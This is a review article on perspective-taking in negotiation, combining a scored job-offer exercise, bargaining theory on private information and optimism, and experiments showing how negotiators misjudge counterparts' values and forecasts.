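# Perspective-taking in negotiation: the evidence on adapting to the other side's beliefs, and its limits

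## What it means to adapt to the other side's view

In a negotiation, two or more parties try to agree on terms that leave each better off than no agreement would. Researchers have studied negotiation empirically only since the 1960s, according to *Embracing Complexity*, a review by Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer (2023). Perspective-taking in negotiation means imagining what the counterpart, the other party to the talks, thinks, wants and believes. Handbooks widely recommend it, and often also advise putting one's own case in terms the counterpart already accepts. Whether either practice brings better agreements, more profit or more honest dealing depends a good deal on how the negotiator uses the other side's view.

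### A job offer with two open issues

Suppose a recruiter and a candidate have settled everything about a job except the signing bonus and the yearly holiday. The candidate wants more of both and the recruiter wants to give less of both, but they do not care equally about the two issues. The points below come from an exercise that Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) used in an experiment with business students, reported in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*. Unzueta's teaching slides, *Linkage Lab 2016* (2017), give the full scoring sheet.

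| Bonus | Candidate | Recruiter | Holiday | Candidate | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,000 | 0 | 25 days | 1,600 | 0 |
| 8% | 3,000 | 400 | 20 days | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 6% | 2,000 | 800 | 15 days | 800 | 2,000 |
| 4% | 1,000 | 1,200 | 10 days | 400 | 3,000 |
| 2% | 0 | 1,600 | 5 days | 0 | 4,000 |

If the two split both issues down the middle, they agree on a 6 per cent bonus and 15 days of holiday, and each gets 2,800 points. If the candidate then gives up five days of holiday for two more percentage points of bonus, each loses 400 points on one issue and gains 1,000 on the other, so both have 3,400. Making the same swap again takes them to 10 per cent and 5 days, where each has 4,000.

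Neither can find that trade from their own column alone. The candidate knows that the bonus matters more to them than the holiday, but whether they can gain anything by giving up holiday depends on the recruiter's points. If the recruiter also had 4,000 points on the bonus and 1,600 on the holiday, the candidate's column would be the same, but the two sides' points would add up to 5,600 in every package, so no swap could help one without hurting the other.

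Negotiation researchers call the total value of an agreement to both sides the joint gain, which here is 5,600 points for the even split and 8,000 for the full trade. Logrolling means conceding on what matters less to oneself in return for what matters more. A negotiation is integrative when some agreements are better for both sides than splitting every issue evenly. Not all of the eight issues in the full exercise allow logrolling. Salary is a distributive issue, meaning that one side's gain equals the other's loss. Every $2,000 of salary moves 1,500 points from one side to the other. Location is a compatible issue, because both sides want the same thing. San Francisco is worth 1,200 points to each of them, and New York is worth nothing to either.

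Negotiators can get compatible issues wrong, even though both sides want the same outcome on them. Unzueta describes a negotiator who assumes the two sides are opposed and makes an unnecessary concession. The counterpart mistakes the concession for a real preference, and they settle on terms that both like less.

Suppose the candidate has another job offer and the recruiter another applicant, each worth 3,000 points. Each side's reservation price, the worst terms it would accept before walking away, is then 3,000 points. The bargaining zone is the set of terms that both sides find at least as good as no deal. Of the twenty-five possible packages in the table, only four give both people at least 3,000 points, and all four combine a bonus of 8 or 10 per cent with a holiday of 5 or 10 days. The even split is not among them, so a pair who haggle around the midpoint may reach an impasse, a failure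 to agree on all or part of the deal, even though good agreements were available.

### Imagining, asking and feeling concern

The candidate can learn the recruiter's priorities by thinking hard about the recruiter's situation or by asking. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, call asking "perspective getting" and contrast it with perspective-taking, which relies only on what a person already knows. Epley makes the same case for a general audience in *Be Mindwise*, arguing that understanding comes from asking and listening.

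Perspective-taking need not improve on a self-centred guess, as Eyal and colleagues explain. People tend to assume that others share their preferences, and thinking about the other person's viewpoint can weaken that assumption. This improves the guess only if the assumption was false. In the job exercise, a candidate who assumed that the recruiter wanted the same things would be wrong about the bonus but right about San Francisco. Correcting for self-centredness on both issues would improve the belief about the bonus but might make the belief about San Francisco less accurate. Imagining the other side's view may still help by bringing to mind facts that a negotiator knew but was about to overlook.

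Asking also has limits. Eyal and colleagues concede that people do not always tell the truth or know their own minds. A counterpart in a negotiation also has an obvious motive to give a slanted answer.

In this literature, empathy means feeling concern for another person. Galinsky and colleagues treat it as an emotional response, and perspective-taking as a matter of thought. A recruiter may feel for a candidate who has to move a family across the country and still have no idea whether that candidate would rather have money or time off. Some evidence suggests that the two help with different tasks. The Program on Negotiation's *Perspective Taking and Empathy in Business Negotiations* describes experiments by the psychologist Debra Gilin and colleagues. In one, pairs of students played a simulated arms race that paid them for disarming and fined them for bombing the other's country. Students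 naturally inclined toward perspective-taking earned more, and kept the peace more often, than the more empathetic ones. In two others, students met in groups of three and then each chose a partner, and a pair went forward only if both had chosen each other. The empathetic students found more matches. The arms-race result relies on the students' existing traits, so some other difference between them may explain it. The partner-choice result is firmer because it also held for students whom the researchers had encouraged to be empathetic.

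Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. Some psychologists use "perspective-taking" as a synonym, as in *Perspectives on Perspective Taking* (2017), a survey of research on how children think about minds. But having the ability is different from using it. Nearly every adult can work out that a recruiter has priorities, but many negotiate without doing so. Theory of mind also covers what others believe about one's own beliefs and goals. A recruiter can consider what a candidate wants, but to bluff, the recruiter must also consider what the candidate thinks the recruiter wants.

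### Guessing, checking, adapting and exploiting

Even with these terms defined, "seeing it from their side" can refer to four separate acts, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

Negotiators use perspective-taking when they guess what the other side wants. For example, a recruiter might notice that the candidate is about to move house and infer that cash matters more to them than holiday. Guessing takes no effort, and the guess may be right. But if the recruiter wrongly guesses that the candidate would love New York and offers it as an incentive, each side loses 1,200 points.

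Checking replaces the guess with information from the counterpart. The recruiter can ask which issue matters more. Unzueta also recommends making several offers at once, all about equally good for the person making them, and seeing which one the counterpart prefers. The recruiter might offer either 10 per cent with 5 days or 2 per cent with 15 days, which are worth 4,000 and 3,600 points to the recruiter. This candidate will take the first package, which is worth 4,000 points to them, over the second, which is worth 800. A candidate with the opposite priorities would take the second. The choice is also somewhat harder to fake than an answer, because a candidate who picks the wrong package to mislead the recruiter may end up with it. Checking works best when both sides are open about their priorities. Unzueta advises students to share these freely but never to reveal their reservation price,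 because a recruiter who knows the least a candidate would accept can offer exactly that.

Adapting means changing what one proposes or how one argues for it. The recruiter who proposes a 10 per cent bonus and 5 days has adapted the offer. A candidate who wants the full bonus could say that moving is expensive and that other firms pay as much. This is direct argument, which presses one's case from one's own premises and in one's own terms. An adapted argument puts the case in terms of the counterpart's premises, values or framing. For example, the candidate could point out that a full bonus would make it possible to accept a short holiday, which keeps the team staffed. Direct argument is the natural standard of comparison because most people argue this way unless told otherwise. A fair comparison of the two has to keep the offer the same, because if the candidate who adapts the argument also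 makes a better offer, nobody can tell which change persuaded the recruiter.

Exploiting means profiting from an error in the counterpart's view while leaving the error in place or making it worse. In Boothby and colleagues' example of a house sale, the seller learns that the buyer wants an early closing date. The seller wants one too, but claims to prefer a late date and offers to give way for a better price. The recruiter could do the same with San Francisco, pretending to prefer New York and then "conceding" in return for $2,000 off the salary. The candidate would give up 1,500 points for something the recruiter was glad to offer. The risk is that the candidate may agree to New York. Both this trick and a good trade depend on accurate knowledge of the other side, so a negotiator who understands the counterpart better is better placed to do either.

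Much of the practical advice that researchers have since tested goes back to *Getting to Yes* (1981), by Roger Fisher and William Ury. They tell negotiators to look for the interests behind people's stated positions, imagine the dispute from the other side's point of view, talk openly about how each side perceives it, and frame proposals to fit the other side's values. The advice covers guessing the other side's view, checking the guess and adapting to what they learn, and Fisher and Ury present it as a way to deal honestly. Many people believe that trying to imagine another person's perspective helps them understand that person. When Eyal and colleagues described tests of interpersonal understanding to 336 online workers, about two thirds predicted that people who tried to adopt the other person's perspective would score higher than people who simply took the test.

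### What counts as a good result

Studies of negotiation measure different things, and a tactic that does well on one measure may do badly on another. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs who reach a deal. Others are joint gain and own profit, which researchers can calculate exactly in the job exercise because it comes with a scoring sheet. Real negotiators seldom have one. Boothby and colleagues criticize the field for relying heavily on simplified simulations among strangers, which they say makes its findings surprisingly hard to apply.

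Satisfaction is harder to define. In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu asked students, members of the public and professional negotiators what they cared about in their past negotiations. The answers fell into four groups: feelings about the terms, about oneself, about the process and about the relationship. Researchers paid little attention to these feelings for a long time. Curhan and colleagues cite a review covering 1993 to 2002 in which only 16 per cent of studies measured perceptions or attitudes.

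The full job exercise shows how far the economic measures can diverge. A recruiter who wins all eight issues gets 13,200 points and leaves the candidate with minus 4,800, a total of 8,400. A pair who split every issue down the middle get 2,400 each, a total of 4,800. The one-sided agreement is better by joint gain, and the entire difference comes from the two compatible issues, where splitting loses points that both people could have had. Trying to win every issue is a poor strategy by agreement rate, because a candidate with any tolerable alternative will leave. A high agreement rate is not always good either, because some agreements are mistakes, as when a candidate with another offer worth 3,000 points settles for 2,800.

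A more profitable deal can be less satisfying because people judge a result against what they hoped for. Curhan and colleagues point to experiments in which negotiators who aimed higher, or focused on their aims, did better but felt worse. Outside a classroom, hardly anyone learns what the best available deal would have been, so this feeling is often the only feedback a negotiator gets. It can also have economic consequences later. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) reports two-round negotiations in which people who felt better after the first round did better in the second, individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for first-round profits. Those feelings also predicted whether people wanted to deal with the same counterpart again, which first-round profits did not.

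Honesty is the measure that researchers most easily leave out, and it is a matter of degree. Boothby and colleagues place paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) and deflection (answering a question with another question) between candour and lying. The recruiter's sham concession over San Francisco raises the recruiter's own profit and leaves the joint gain unchanged. The candidate may still be pleased, believing that the recruiter gave something up, so a researcher who records only points and satisfaction will count the negotiation as a success.

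## What bargaining theory says a better model of the other side is worth

Knowing more about a counterpart can make a deal possible, but it can also make the deal worse for them. In simple enough cases, bargaining theory lets us calculate how large each effect should be.

### One offer to a buyer of unknown value

A seller owns an object that is worth nothing to them, and a single buyer wants it. The buyer's reservation price, here the most they would pay, is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The seller names one price, the buyer accepts or refuses, and there is no second offer.

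At a price of *p* dollars, the buyer accepts if the object is worth more than *p* to them, which happens with probability (100 − *p*)/100. The seller therefore earns *p*(100 − *p*)/100 on average, which is highest when *p* is 50. Half of all buyers accept that price, so the seller makes $25 on average. The buyers who accept value the object at $75 on average, so they gain an average of $25, or $12.50 averaged over all buyers. The total surplus averages $37.50.

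A seller who knew the buyer's reservation price would ask for exactly that amount, or a cent less to be sure of the sale. Every buyer would then buy, and the total surplus would rise to $50, the average value of the object. The seller would take all of this surplus. Half of the seller's extra $25 comes from sales that would otherwise have failed, and the other half is surplus the buyer would otherwise have kept. Knowing a reservation price can therefore both create value and shift it, and the seller's profit alone is not enough to separate the two.

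Less precise knowledge can have a different effect. Suppose the seller learns only whether the buyer's value is above or below $50. If it is above, the best price is still $50, and the sale is now certain. If it is below, the best price falls to $25, and half of these buyers accept.

| What the seller knows | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range, $0 to $100 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
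| Whether the value is above or below $50 | $31.25 | $15.63 | $46.88 |
| The exact value | $50.00 | $0.00 | $50.00 |

No buyer pays more than before, and buyers with values between $25 and $50 now buy the object. Other hints leave buyers worse off. For example, a seller who learns that the value is above $75 will raise the price to $75.

Errors are expensive for a seller who prices this finely. If the seller believes the item is worth $80 to the buyer and it is really worth $70, they ask for $80 and sell nothing, when they would have sold at the uninformed price of $50. Asking the buyer doesn't easily fix this, because the buyer has an incentive to understate the value.

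### When both sides have something to hide

The waste in this example disappears if the buyer makes the offer. The buyer knows that the object is worthless to the seller, so he offers a cent and every sale goes through. This no longer works once the seller also has a private value, because the buyer then faces the same temptation to risk losing the sale for a better price.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, model a buyer and a seller bargaining over one object, where each knows their own value for it but not the other's. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range. The ranges overlap, so either side may value the object more. The paper proves that when both sides act in their own interest, no bargaining procedure can meet three conditions together: the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it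 more, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider puts in money.

The proof uses the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure. In an equilibrium of any procedure, each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's. A mediator could ask both sides for their true values and then carry out those strategies for them. If either side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original procedure, so that strategy would not have been its best reply. It is therefore enough to study mediators to whom both sides tell the truth.

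Getting negotiators to report their values honestly is expensive. A mediator can remove a buyer's reason to understate their value by making the price independent of what the buyer reports. For example, the mediator could charge the buyer the seller's value and pay the seller the buyer's value. If the object is worth $80 to the buyer and $30 to the seller, the buyer pays $30, the seller receives $80, and the mediator has to supply the missing $50, which is the entire gain from the trade. In the standard case, where both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives a minimum subsidy averaging $16.67 per negotiation. That equals the average gain from efficient trade, so no cheaper arrangement exists.

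Without a subsidy, the best any procedure can do in this case is complete the trades in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. A simple procedure in which each side writes down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher, achieves this. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had found an equilibrium of this game in which the seller asks for two thirds of their value plus $25, and the buyer bids two thirds of theirs plus $8.33. A seller with a value of $40 then asks for $51.67 and a buyer with a value of $60 bids $48.33, so they don't trade, even though a deal would have been worth $20 to them jointly.

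Such pairs miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the trades with the least to gain, so the pairs lose only about 16 per cent of the possible value. For a wider class of cases, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that private information eliminates at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

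The theorem also has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give one in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with each value equally likely. A fixed price of 2 then allows every worthwhile trade, because with so few possible values a small lie gains nothing.

The traders in this model already reason perfectly about each other. They know the range of values the counterpart might have and how a person with each value would bid. More careful perspective-taking would not save the lost deals, because only the counterpart knows their actual value, and they profit by misstating it.

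### When the parties disagree about the facts

Two sides can also fail to agree when neither is hiding anything, because they expect different outcomes. Lawsuits are the standard example. Landes's *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (1974) is an early source for the economic model of settlement. Shavell's *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (1981) states the condition under which a case goes to trial and applies it under different rules on legal costs.

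Let *W* be the sum the court will award if the plaintiff wins. The plaintiff puts the probability of winning at *p*, and the defendant puts the probability that the plaintiff wins at *q*. A trial would cost the plaintiff *c* and the defendant *d*. If both care only about average results, the least the plaintiff will accept is *pW* − *c*, and the most the defendant will pay is *qW* + *d*. A bargaining zone exists if the plaintiff's minimum is no higher than the defendant's maximum. Rearranging the terms shows that the case goes to court when

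(*p* − *q*)*W* > *c* + *d*.

In words, the gap between the two expected awards has to exceed the combined legal costs.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The plaintiff thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, while the defendant thinks she has a 40% chance. The plaintiff expects an award of $70,000, so after trial costs she will accept no less than $60,000. The defendant expects to pay an award of $40,000 plus trial costs, so he will offer no more than $50,000. They go to court because their expected awards differ by $30,000, which is more than their combined trial costs of $20,000. If both had put her chance at 55%, they would both have accepted any settlement between $45,000 and $65,000.

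Confidence alone does not cause trials. A plaintiff who is 90 per cent sure of winning will settle for something between 80 and 90 with a defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at 80 per cent. The parties also don't have to agree completely to settle. In the first example, a defendant who moved from 0.4 to 0.5 would pay up to 60, which is just enough for a settlement.

The rule on who pays the lawyers also matters. Shavell shows that, once a plaintiff has sued, trials are more likely if the loser pays both sides' costs, provided the two sides agree on the size of the award, because each optimistic side expects the other to pay. Suppose the award would be 100 and a trial would cost the two sides 20 in total. The plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.6 and the defendant puts it at 0.42, so their estimates of the expected award differ by 18. When each side pays its own costs,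 settling saves them 20, which is more than 18, so they can settle. When the loser pays, the plaintiff expects legal costs of 8 and the defendant 8.4. The expected saving falls to 16.4, so they go to trial.

A defendant in the first example could understand the plaintiff's position perfectly and still refuse to pay 60 to avoid an expected loss of 50. At least one of them has to change their estimate, which is harder when each side tends to predict a verdict in its own favour. Learning the other side's estimate would be enough to bring the two estimates together if both sides had started from the same beliefs and seen different evidence, because each estimate would then be a clue to the evidence behind it. But two people who started with different beliefs can know each other's estimates exactly and still disagree.

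### Waiting for the other side to learn

*Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, a 2003 paper by the economist Muhamet Yildiz, showed that optimism is an incomplete explanation for long negotiations, even though it can rule out a settlement. In his model two people divide a sum of money that loses value with every day of delay. Each day one of them is chosen by chance to propose a split, and the other accepts or refuses. The right to propose is valuable because refusing means waiting another day, when the money will be worth less. Both are optimistic if their estimates of their own chances of proposing add up to more than 100 per cent.

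Suppose two people are splitting a sum that is worth $1 today, 70 cents tomorrow and nothing after that, and each is certain of making tomorrow's offer. Whoever makes that offer can take all 70 cents, because the other person would get nothing by refusing. Each therefore insists on at least 70 cents today, and they wait because the two demands add up to at least $1.40, more than the $1 available.

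Now suppose the game lasts four days, with the sum shrinking by 30 per cent a day and each person certain of making every remaining offer. They would not agree on the third day, because each would expect to take everything on the fourth. Refusing an offer on the second day therefore means waiting until the fourth, when only 49 per cent of the second day's money will be left. The person refusing would expect to get all of that, so the proposer has to offer 49 per cent and can keep 51. On the first day, each expects to be the second-day proposer, but 51 per cent of the 70 cents left by then is only about 36 cents. The two claims total less than the dollar available, so they agree at once.

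Yildiz's theorem generalizes the example by showing that two sides who will remain optimistic for long enough agree immediately. Waiting gains them little because a counterpart who is still confident tomorrow will still demand a lot. The theorem assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs, that the order of past proposals does not change anyone's forecast, and that each side is optimistic about its share of a future agreement with the other. The result can fail if each side is instead optimistic about a deal with someone else, because it can wait for that deal without anyone's consent.

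Ortner (2012), in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, found another exception, which arises when the amount at stake can grow. Suppose $84 is on the table, each day there is an even chance that it will rise to $100 and stay there, and each day of waiting costs 10 per cent. A single owner would take the $84, because waiting is worth only about $82. By Ortner's formulas, two people who are each certain of making the next offer expect about $43 apiece from waiting, or $86 in total, so they wait. This wasteful waiting disappears as the time between offers shrinks, and in the limit the two wait only when a single owner would.

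Learning makes a much bigger difference. Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade*, published a year after the first theorem, lets both sides revise their forecasts as they watch who gets to propose. A person who believes they have the stronger position expects events to show this and the counterpart to then accept worse terms, so waiting can be worthwhile. The counterpart expects events to show the opposite and waits too.

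The model assumes that the two sides see the same events, know each other's beliefs and are equally firm in their own. Early events change their opinions a lot, and later ones change them less. Under these assumptions, both sides can work out at the start exactly when they will settle.

Suppose one side gives itself a 60 per cent chance of making any given offer, the other gives itself 80 per cent, and each holds its view as firmly as if it rested on five past observations. If each round of delay destroys 1 per cent of the value, Yildiz's formulas imply that they settle after seven or eight rounds, having lost 7 or 8 per cent of it. They still disagree at that point, and their optimism would remain large enough to matter until about round 193. They settle because neither expects the other to learn much more. If the same opinions were as firm as fifty observations would make them, they would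 agree immediately. Greater patience can lengthen the delay, which can grow without limit as the loss per round shrinks.

Vasserman and Yildiz (2018), in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, model lawsuits in which a decisive piece of evidence, such as an internal memo, may turn up before the trial. Each side expects the evidence to favour its own case. If it appears, the two sides settle at once. Otherwise the outcome depends on how optimistic they are. Mildly optimistic parties settle immediately or some time before the deadline, moderately optimistic ones settle at the deadline, and very optimistic ones go to trial.

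In these models, the common advice to be patient and let the facts persuade the other side is sound only if the facts favour the negotiator who follows it. Both sides believe the facts favour them.

### Betting on the difference

Two sides that disagree about a future event do not need to persuade each other if they can agree to a contingent contract, in which payments depend on that event.

Suppose the owner of a small business is selling it, and the price depends on whether it will meet next year's sales target. The seller gives this an 80 per cent chance and the buyer gives it 30 per cent. The seller wants at least 80 (again in thousands of dollars) and the buyer will pay at most 60 on average, so no fixed price suits both. They could agree on 42 now and another 50 if the business meets the target. The seller expects to receive 42 + 0.8 × 50 = 82 and the buyer expects to pay 42 + 0.3 ×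 50 = 57, so both find the terms acceptable.

The buyer's and seller's estimates differ by 50 percentage points, so each dollar of bonus is worth 50 cents more to the seller than the buyer expects it to cost. They start 20 apart, so the bonus must be at least 40 to close the gap. With a bonus of 50, any upfront payment between 40 and 45 satisfies both.

To propose such a contract, a negotiator has to know what the counterpart believes but does not have to change that belief. The offer also tests whether the counterpart really holds it. A seller who claims the chance is 80 per cent but privately thinks it is 30 per cent would value these terms at only 57 and would turn them down.

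The arithmetic depends on both sides being able to verify the result and neither being able to tamper with it. A buyer who takes over the business also controls the sales team, and might let it miss the target to save 50. People who dislike risk will demand something extra for bearing it. If the seller is very eager to bet, the buyer should wonder what the seller knows. There is also a moral question about whether one may bet against a belief one knows to be false. The method does not suit lawsuits in which the parties disagree about the verdict, because a payment that depended on the verdict would still require a trial and its costs.

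### Counterparts who do not play the equilibrium

Equilibrium reasoning is hard because each side has to find a strategy that is the best reply to the other's, while the other does the same. In experiments, people facing a game for the first time seldom reason this way. Many are better described by the level-k model, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Hardly anyone actually plays at level 0, which is mainly what level-1 players assume about others. Most people are at one of the lowest two or three levels.

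In *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, Crawford (2015) applied this model to the game in which both sides write down a price and trade at the midpoint. Suppose a buyer thinks that sellers' asking prices are spread evenly from some lowest price upward. A slightly higher bid wins over a few more sellers but raises the price paid to all the sellers who would have accepted the lower bid. The two effects balance when the bid equals two thirds of the buyer's value for the item plus one third of the lowest asking price.

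The lowest asking price a buyer expects depends on the buyer's level of reasoning. A level-1 buyer thinks the seller might ask for anything from $0 up, while a level-2 buyer expects a level-1 seller, who never asks for less than $33.33. The table shows how this affects a buyer who values the item at $60. The last two columns describe pairs in which both sides reason in the same way.

| Buyer's reasoning | Lowest price expected | Bid | Gap in values needed for a trade | Share of pairs who trade |
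|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $0 | $40.00 | $50.00 | 12.5% |
| Equilibrium | $25.00 | $48.33 | $25.00 | 28% |
| Level 2 | $33.33 | $51.11 | $16.67 | 35% |

Against a level-1 seller, the $60 buyer's best bid is $51.11, which earns $3.56 on average. The equilibrium bid of $48.33 assumes a seller who also plays the equilibrium strategy, but it still earns $3.47 against a level-1 seller. A buyer who treats the seller as random bids $40 and earns only $2.17. Most of the benefit comes from recognizing that the seller has reasons for their price, and much less comes from working out exactly how they reason.

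Two level-2 players complete more trades than Myerson and Satterthwaite's best procedure does. The theorem allows this because it assumes that both sides have correct beliefs. Each level-2 player wrongly expects an aggressive counterpart and so makes a more generous offer. If the $60 buyer discovered that the seller was level 2, and so might ask for as little as $22.22, the buyer would lower the bid to $47.41. This more accurate belief would raise the buyer's profit but reduce the joint gain, because the pair would now need a gap of $22.22 to trade instead of $16.67.

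Other procedures can also make use of limited reasoning. Kneeland's *Mechanism design with level-k types* shows that fully efficient trade between a buyer and a seller is always possible when traders reason in levels. But the level-k model can guide negotiators only in a narrow range of situations, because the evidence for it comes mainly from people's first attempts at unfamiliar games. Crawford accepts that players with enough experience of similar games can learn to play an equilibrium, so predictions for a professional dealer should differ from those for a first-time house buyer.

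### What the models leave out

Most of these models have one object and one price, so they have no equivalent of the trade between bonus and holiday in the job exercise. Economists are still extending the theory in that direction. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study two people negotiating over two assets, a setup they describe as a minimal departure from the classical models.

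Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result depends on how people value money as well as on private information. They assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much money they have and whether or not they own the object. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and finds that efficient trade is possible if people's preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information.

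Yildiz's theorems assume that each side knows exactly how confident the other is. Real negotiators have to infer this, and they have reason to mislead each other, because in his models a person whose optimism is common knowledge gets a better deal. Yildiz expects negotiators with private beliefs to try to build a reputation for optimism, which could also delay agreement.

Wording has no effect in any of these models. Beliefs change only in response to evidence, and whether an offer is acceptable depends only on its terms, so a direct argument and an adapted argument for the same offer would have the same result. The models also leave out feelings. In the first example, the fully informed seller takes all but a cent of the surplus because a buyer with a value of $100 accepts a price of $99.99. A real buyer who realized what the seller was doing might well refuse, even though accepting would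 leave them a cent better off.

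## Experiments on how accurately negotiators read each other

Most bargaining models assume that each side has a roughly accurate idea of what the other might want. Experimenters can test this by asking negotiators to estimate something about their counterpart, then comparing the estimates with the payoffs the experimenters set or with the counterpart's own answer to the same question. Negotiators tend to err in predictable directions, and trying to imagine the other side's view has done little to correct these errors.

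### Assuming that the other side wants the opposite

In *Social Perception in Negotiation* (1990), Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie had pairs of people bargain over several issues and asked them, at different points, what each outcome was worth to the counterpart. Most began with what researchers call the fixed-pie assumption, the belief that the counterpart's interests were directly opposed to their own. Many partly corrected this assumption within the first few minutes, and those who understood the counterpart's interests early earned more. Others finished without noticing that both sides wanted the same thing on one issue.

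In the job exercise, a candidate who made the fixed-pie assumption would fill in the recruiter's column by reversing their own. They would think a 2 per cent bonus was worth 4,000 points to the recruiter, when it was worth 1,600, and that 5 days of holiday were worth 1,600, when they were worth 4,000. They would therefore see no trade that could help both sides, and they would also expect the recruiter to prefer New York.

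The candidate is wrong about the bonus because they assume the recruiter shares their priorities, and wrong about the city because they assume the recruiter has the opposite preference. Being less self-centred would help only with the mistake about the bonus.

### Owners and buyers

People tend to value a thing more once they own it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. A buyer who estimates the seller's price from their own valuation will therefore guess too low. In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) gave Cornell University mugs to a random half of 61 students. Owners stated the lowest price they would accept, and the others stated the highest they would pay. Everyone then guessed the other group's average answer.

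| | Average answer | Other side's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' lowest selling price | $5.40 | $4.06 |
| Buyers' highest price | $1.56 | $2.93 |

Both groups expected owners to want more than buyers would pay, but they estimated the difference at about $2.50 when it was actually $3.84. Students who had already studied the endowment effect in class, using a very similar mug experiment as the example, were no more accurate. In a second experiment, a $2 reward for a close guess had no significant effect.

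The same mistake can lose a buyer the deal. In a third experiment, some students acted as buyers' agents, each with $10 and one chance to make an offer for a mug. They kept the change if the owner accepted. Their offers averaged $4.92, and owners accepted only 19 per cent of them. An offer of $6.50 would have succeeded 62 per cent of the time and earned an agent $2.15 on average, instead of the 75 cents agents averaged. In a fourth experiment, students whose deals had failed rated the other person's greed as a more likely explanation than the effect of owning or not owning a mug.

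That experiment also included a small test of perspective-taking. About half of the 21 agents first imagined that they owned a mug and wrote down the price they would want for it. They wrote $5.45 on average, while the actual owners wanted $7.38, and they offered no more than the other agents did. In a fifth experiment, agents who had been given a mug of their own offered more for another person's mug ($6.24) than agents who had not ($5.36). Agents seem to have learned something about ownership from having a mug that they could not work out by imagining it.

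Feedback helps too, but what negotiators learn from it may apply only to the object being traded. Van Boven and his co-authors describe related research in which agents made offers to five owners in turn and learned each owner's price after making the offer. By the fifth round, their offers nearly matched the owners' prices. When trading moved to a different object, the offers fell back to their starting level.

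None of these agents could talk to the owner. In an ordinary sale, the owner can say that an offer is too low, although a buyer who attributes high prices to greed may not believe it.

### What a seller's acceptance reveals

A buyer can also go wrong by overlooking what the seller knows. William Samuelson and Max Bazerman studied this mistake in *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations* (1985), using a problem called "Acquiring a Company". A bidder makes a single offer for a firm whose value to its current owner, *v*, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. Only the owner knows *v*. The firm would be worth 1.5*v* under the bidder's management, and the owner will accept any offer of at least *v*.

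Most people bid between $50 and $75, but every positive bid loses money on average. A price in that range seems to benefit both sides because the average firm is worth $50 to its owner and $75 to the bidder, but that average includes firms whose owners would reject the bid. An owner accepts a bid of *b* only if the firm is worth no more than *b* to them. The firms a bidder can buy at that price are therefore worth an average of *b*/2 to their owners and 1.5 × *b*/2 = 0.75*b* to the bidder, who loses an average of a quarter of the price on each purchase. A bid of $60, for example, succeeds 60 per cent of the time and then loses $15 on average, so the expected loss is $9 per bid. The best bid is zero, even though the firm is always worth more to the bidder than to its owner.

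Practice does not help much. In *An Evaluation of Learning in the Bilateral Winner's Curse* (1991), Sheryl Ball, Bazerman and John Carroll had 72 business students play the game twenty times with feedback, and only five learned to avoid the losses. One likely reason is that the result of any single round is misleading. Someone who keeps bidding $60 will lose money in 40 per cent of rounds, make money in 20 per cent and have the bid refused in the rest. Since a third of the purchases make money, it is easy to blame the others on bad luck.

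The mug buyers needed to know how it feels to own something, while the bidder for the company has to work out which owners would accept an offer and what that implies about the firm.

### One accident, two forecasts

Even negotiators who have read the same documents may predict different outcomes. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 49 pairs of business students 27 pages of material about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student in each pair played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. A judge had read the same pages and decided on an award of $30,560, but the students did not know the amount. Each student first privately predicted the award, with a reward for getting close.

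The pair then had thirty minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a settlement cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they never settled, the plaintiff received the judge's award. The money was imaginary, but the results counted toward the students' course grades.

In the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, plaintiffs predicted an award about $21,800 higher than defendants did, and 35 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. Across the whole experiment, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,600 in pairs who settled and $41,800 in pairs who did not, as the economic model of lawsuits predicts.

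That relationship alone does not prove that biased forecasts cause impasse. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier experiment with the same case, in which some students learned which side they were on only after reading the material. Their predictions showed no self-serving bias, and they settled more successfully. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. If so, people who know their side while reading give more weight to whatever supports it.

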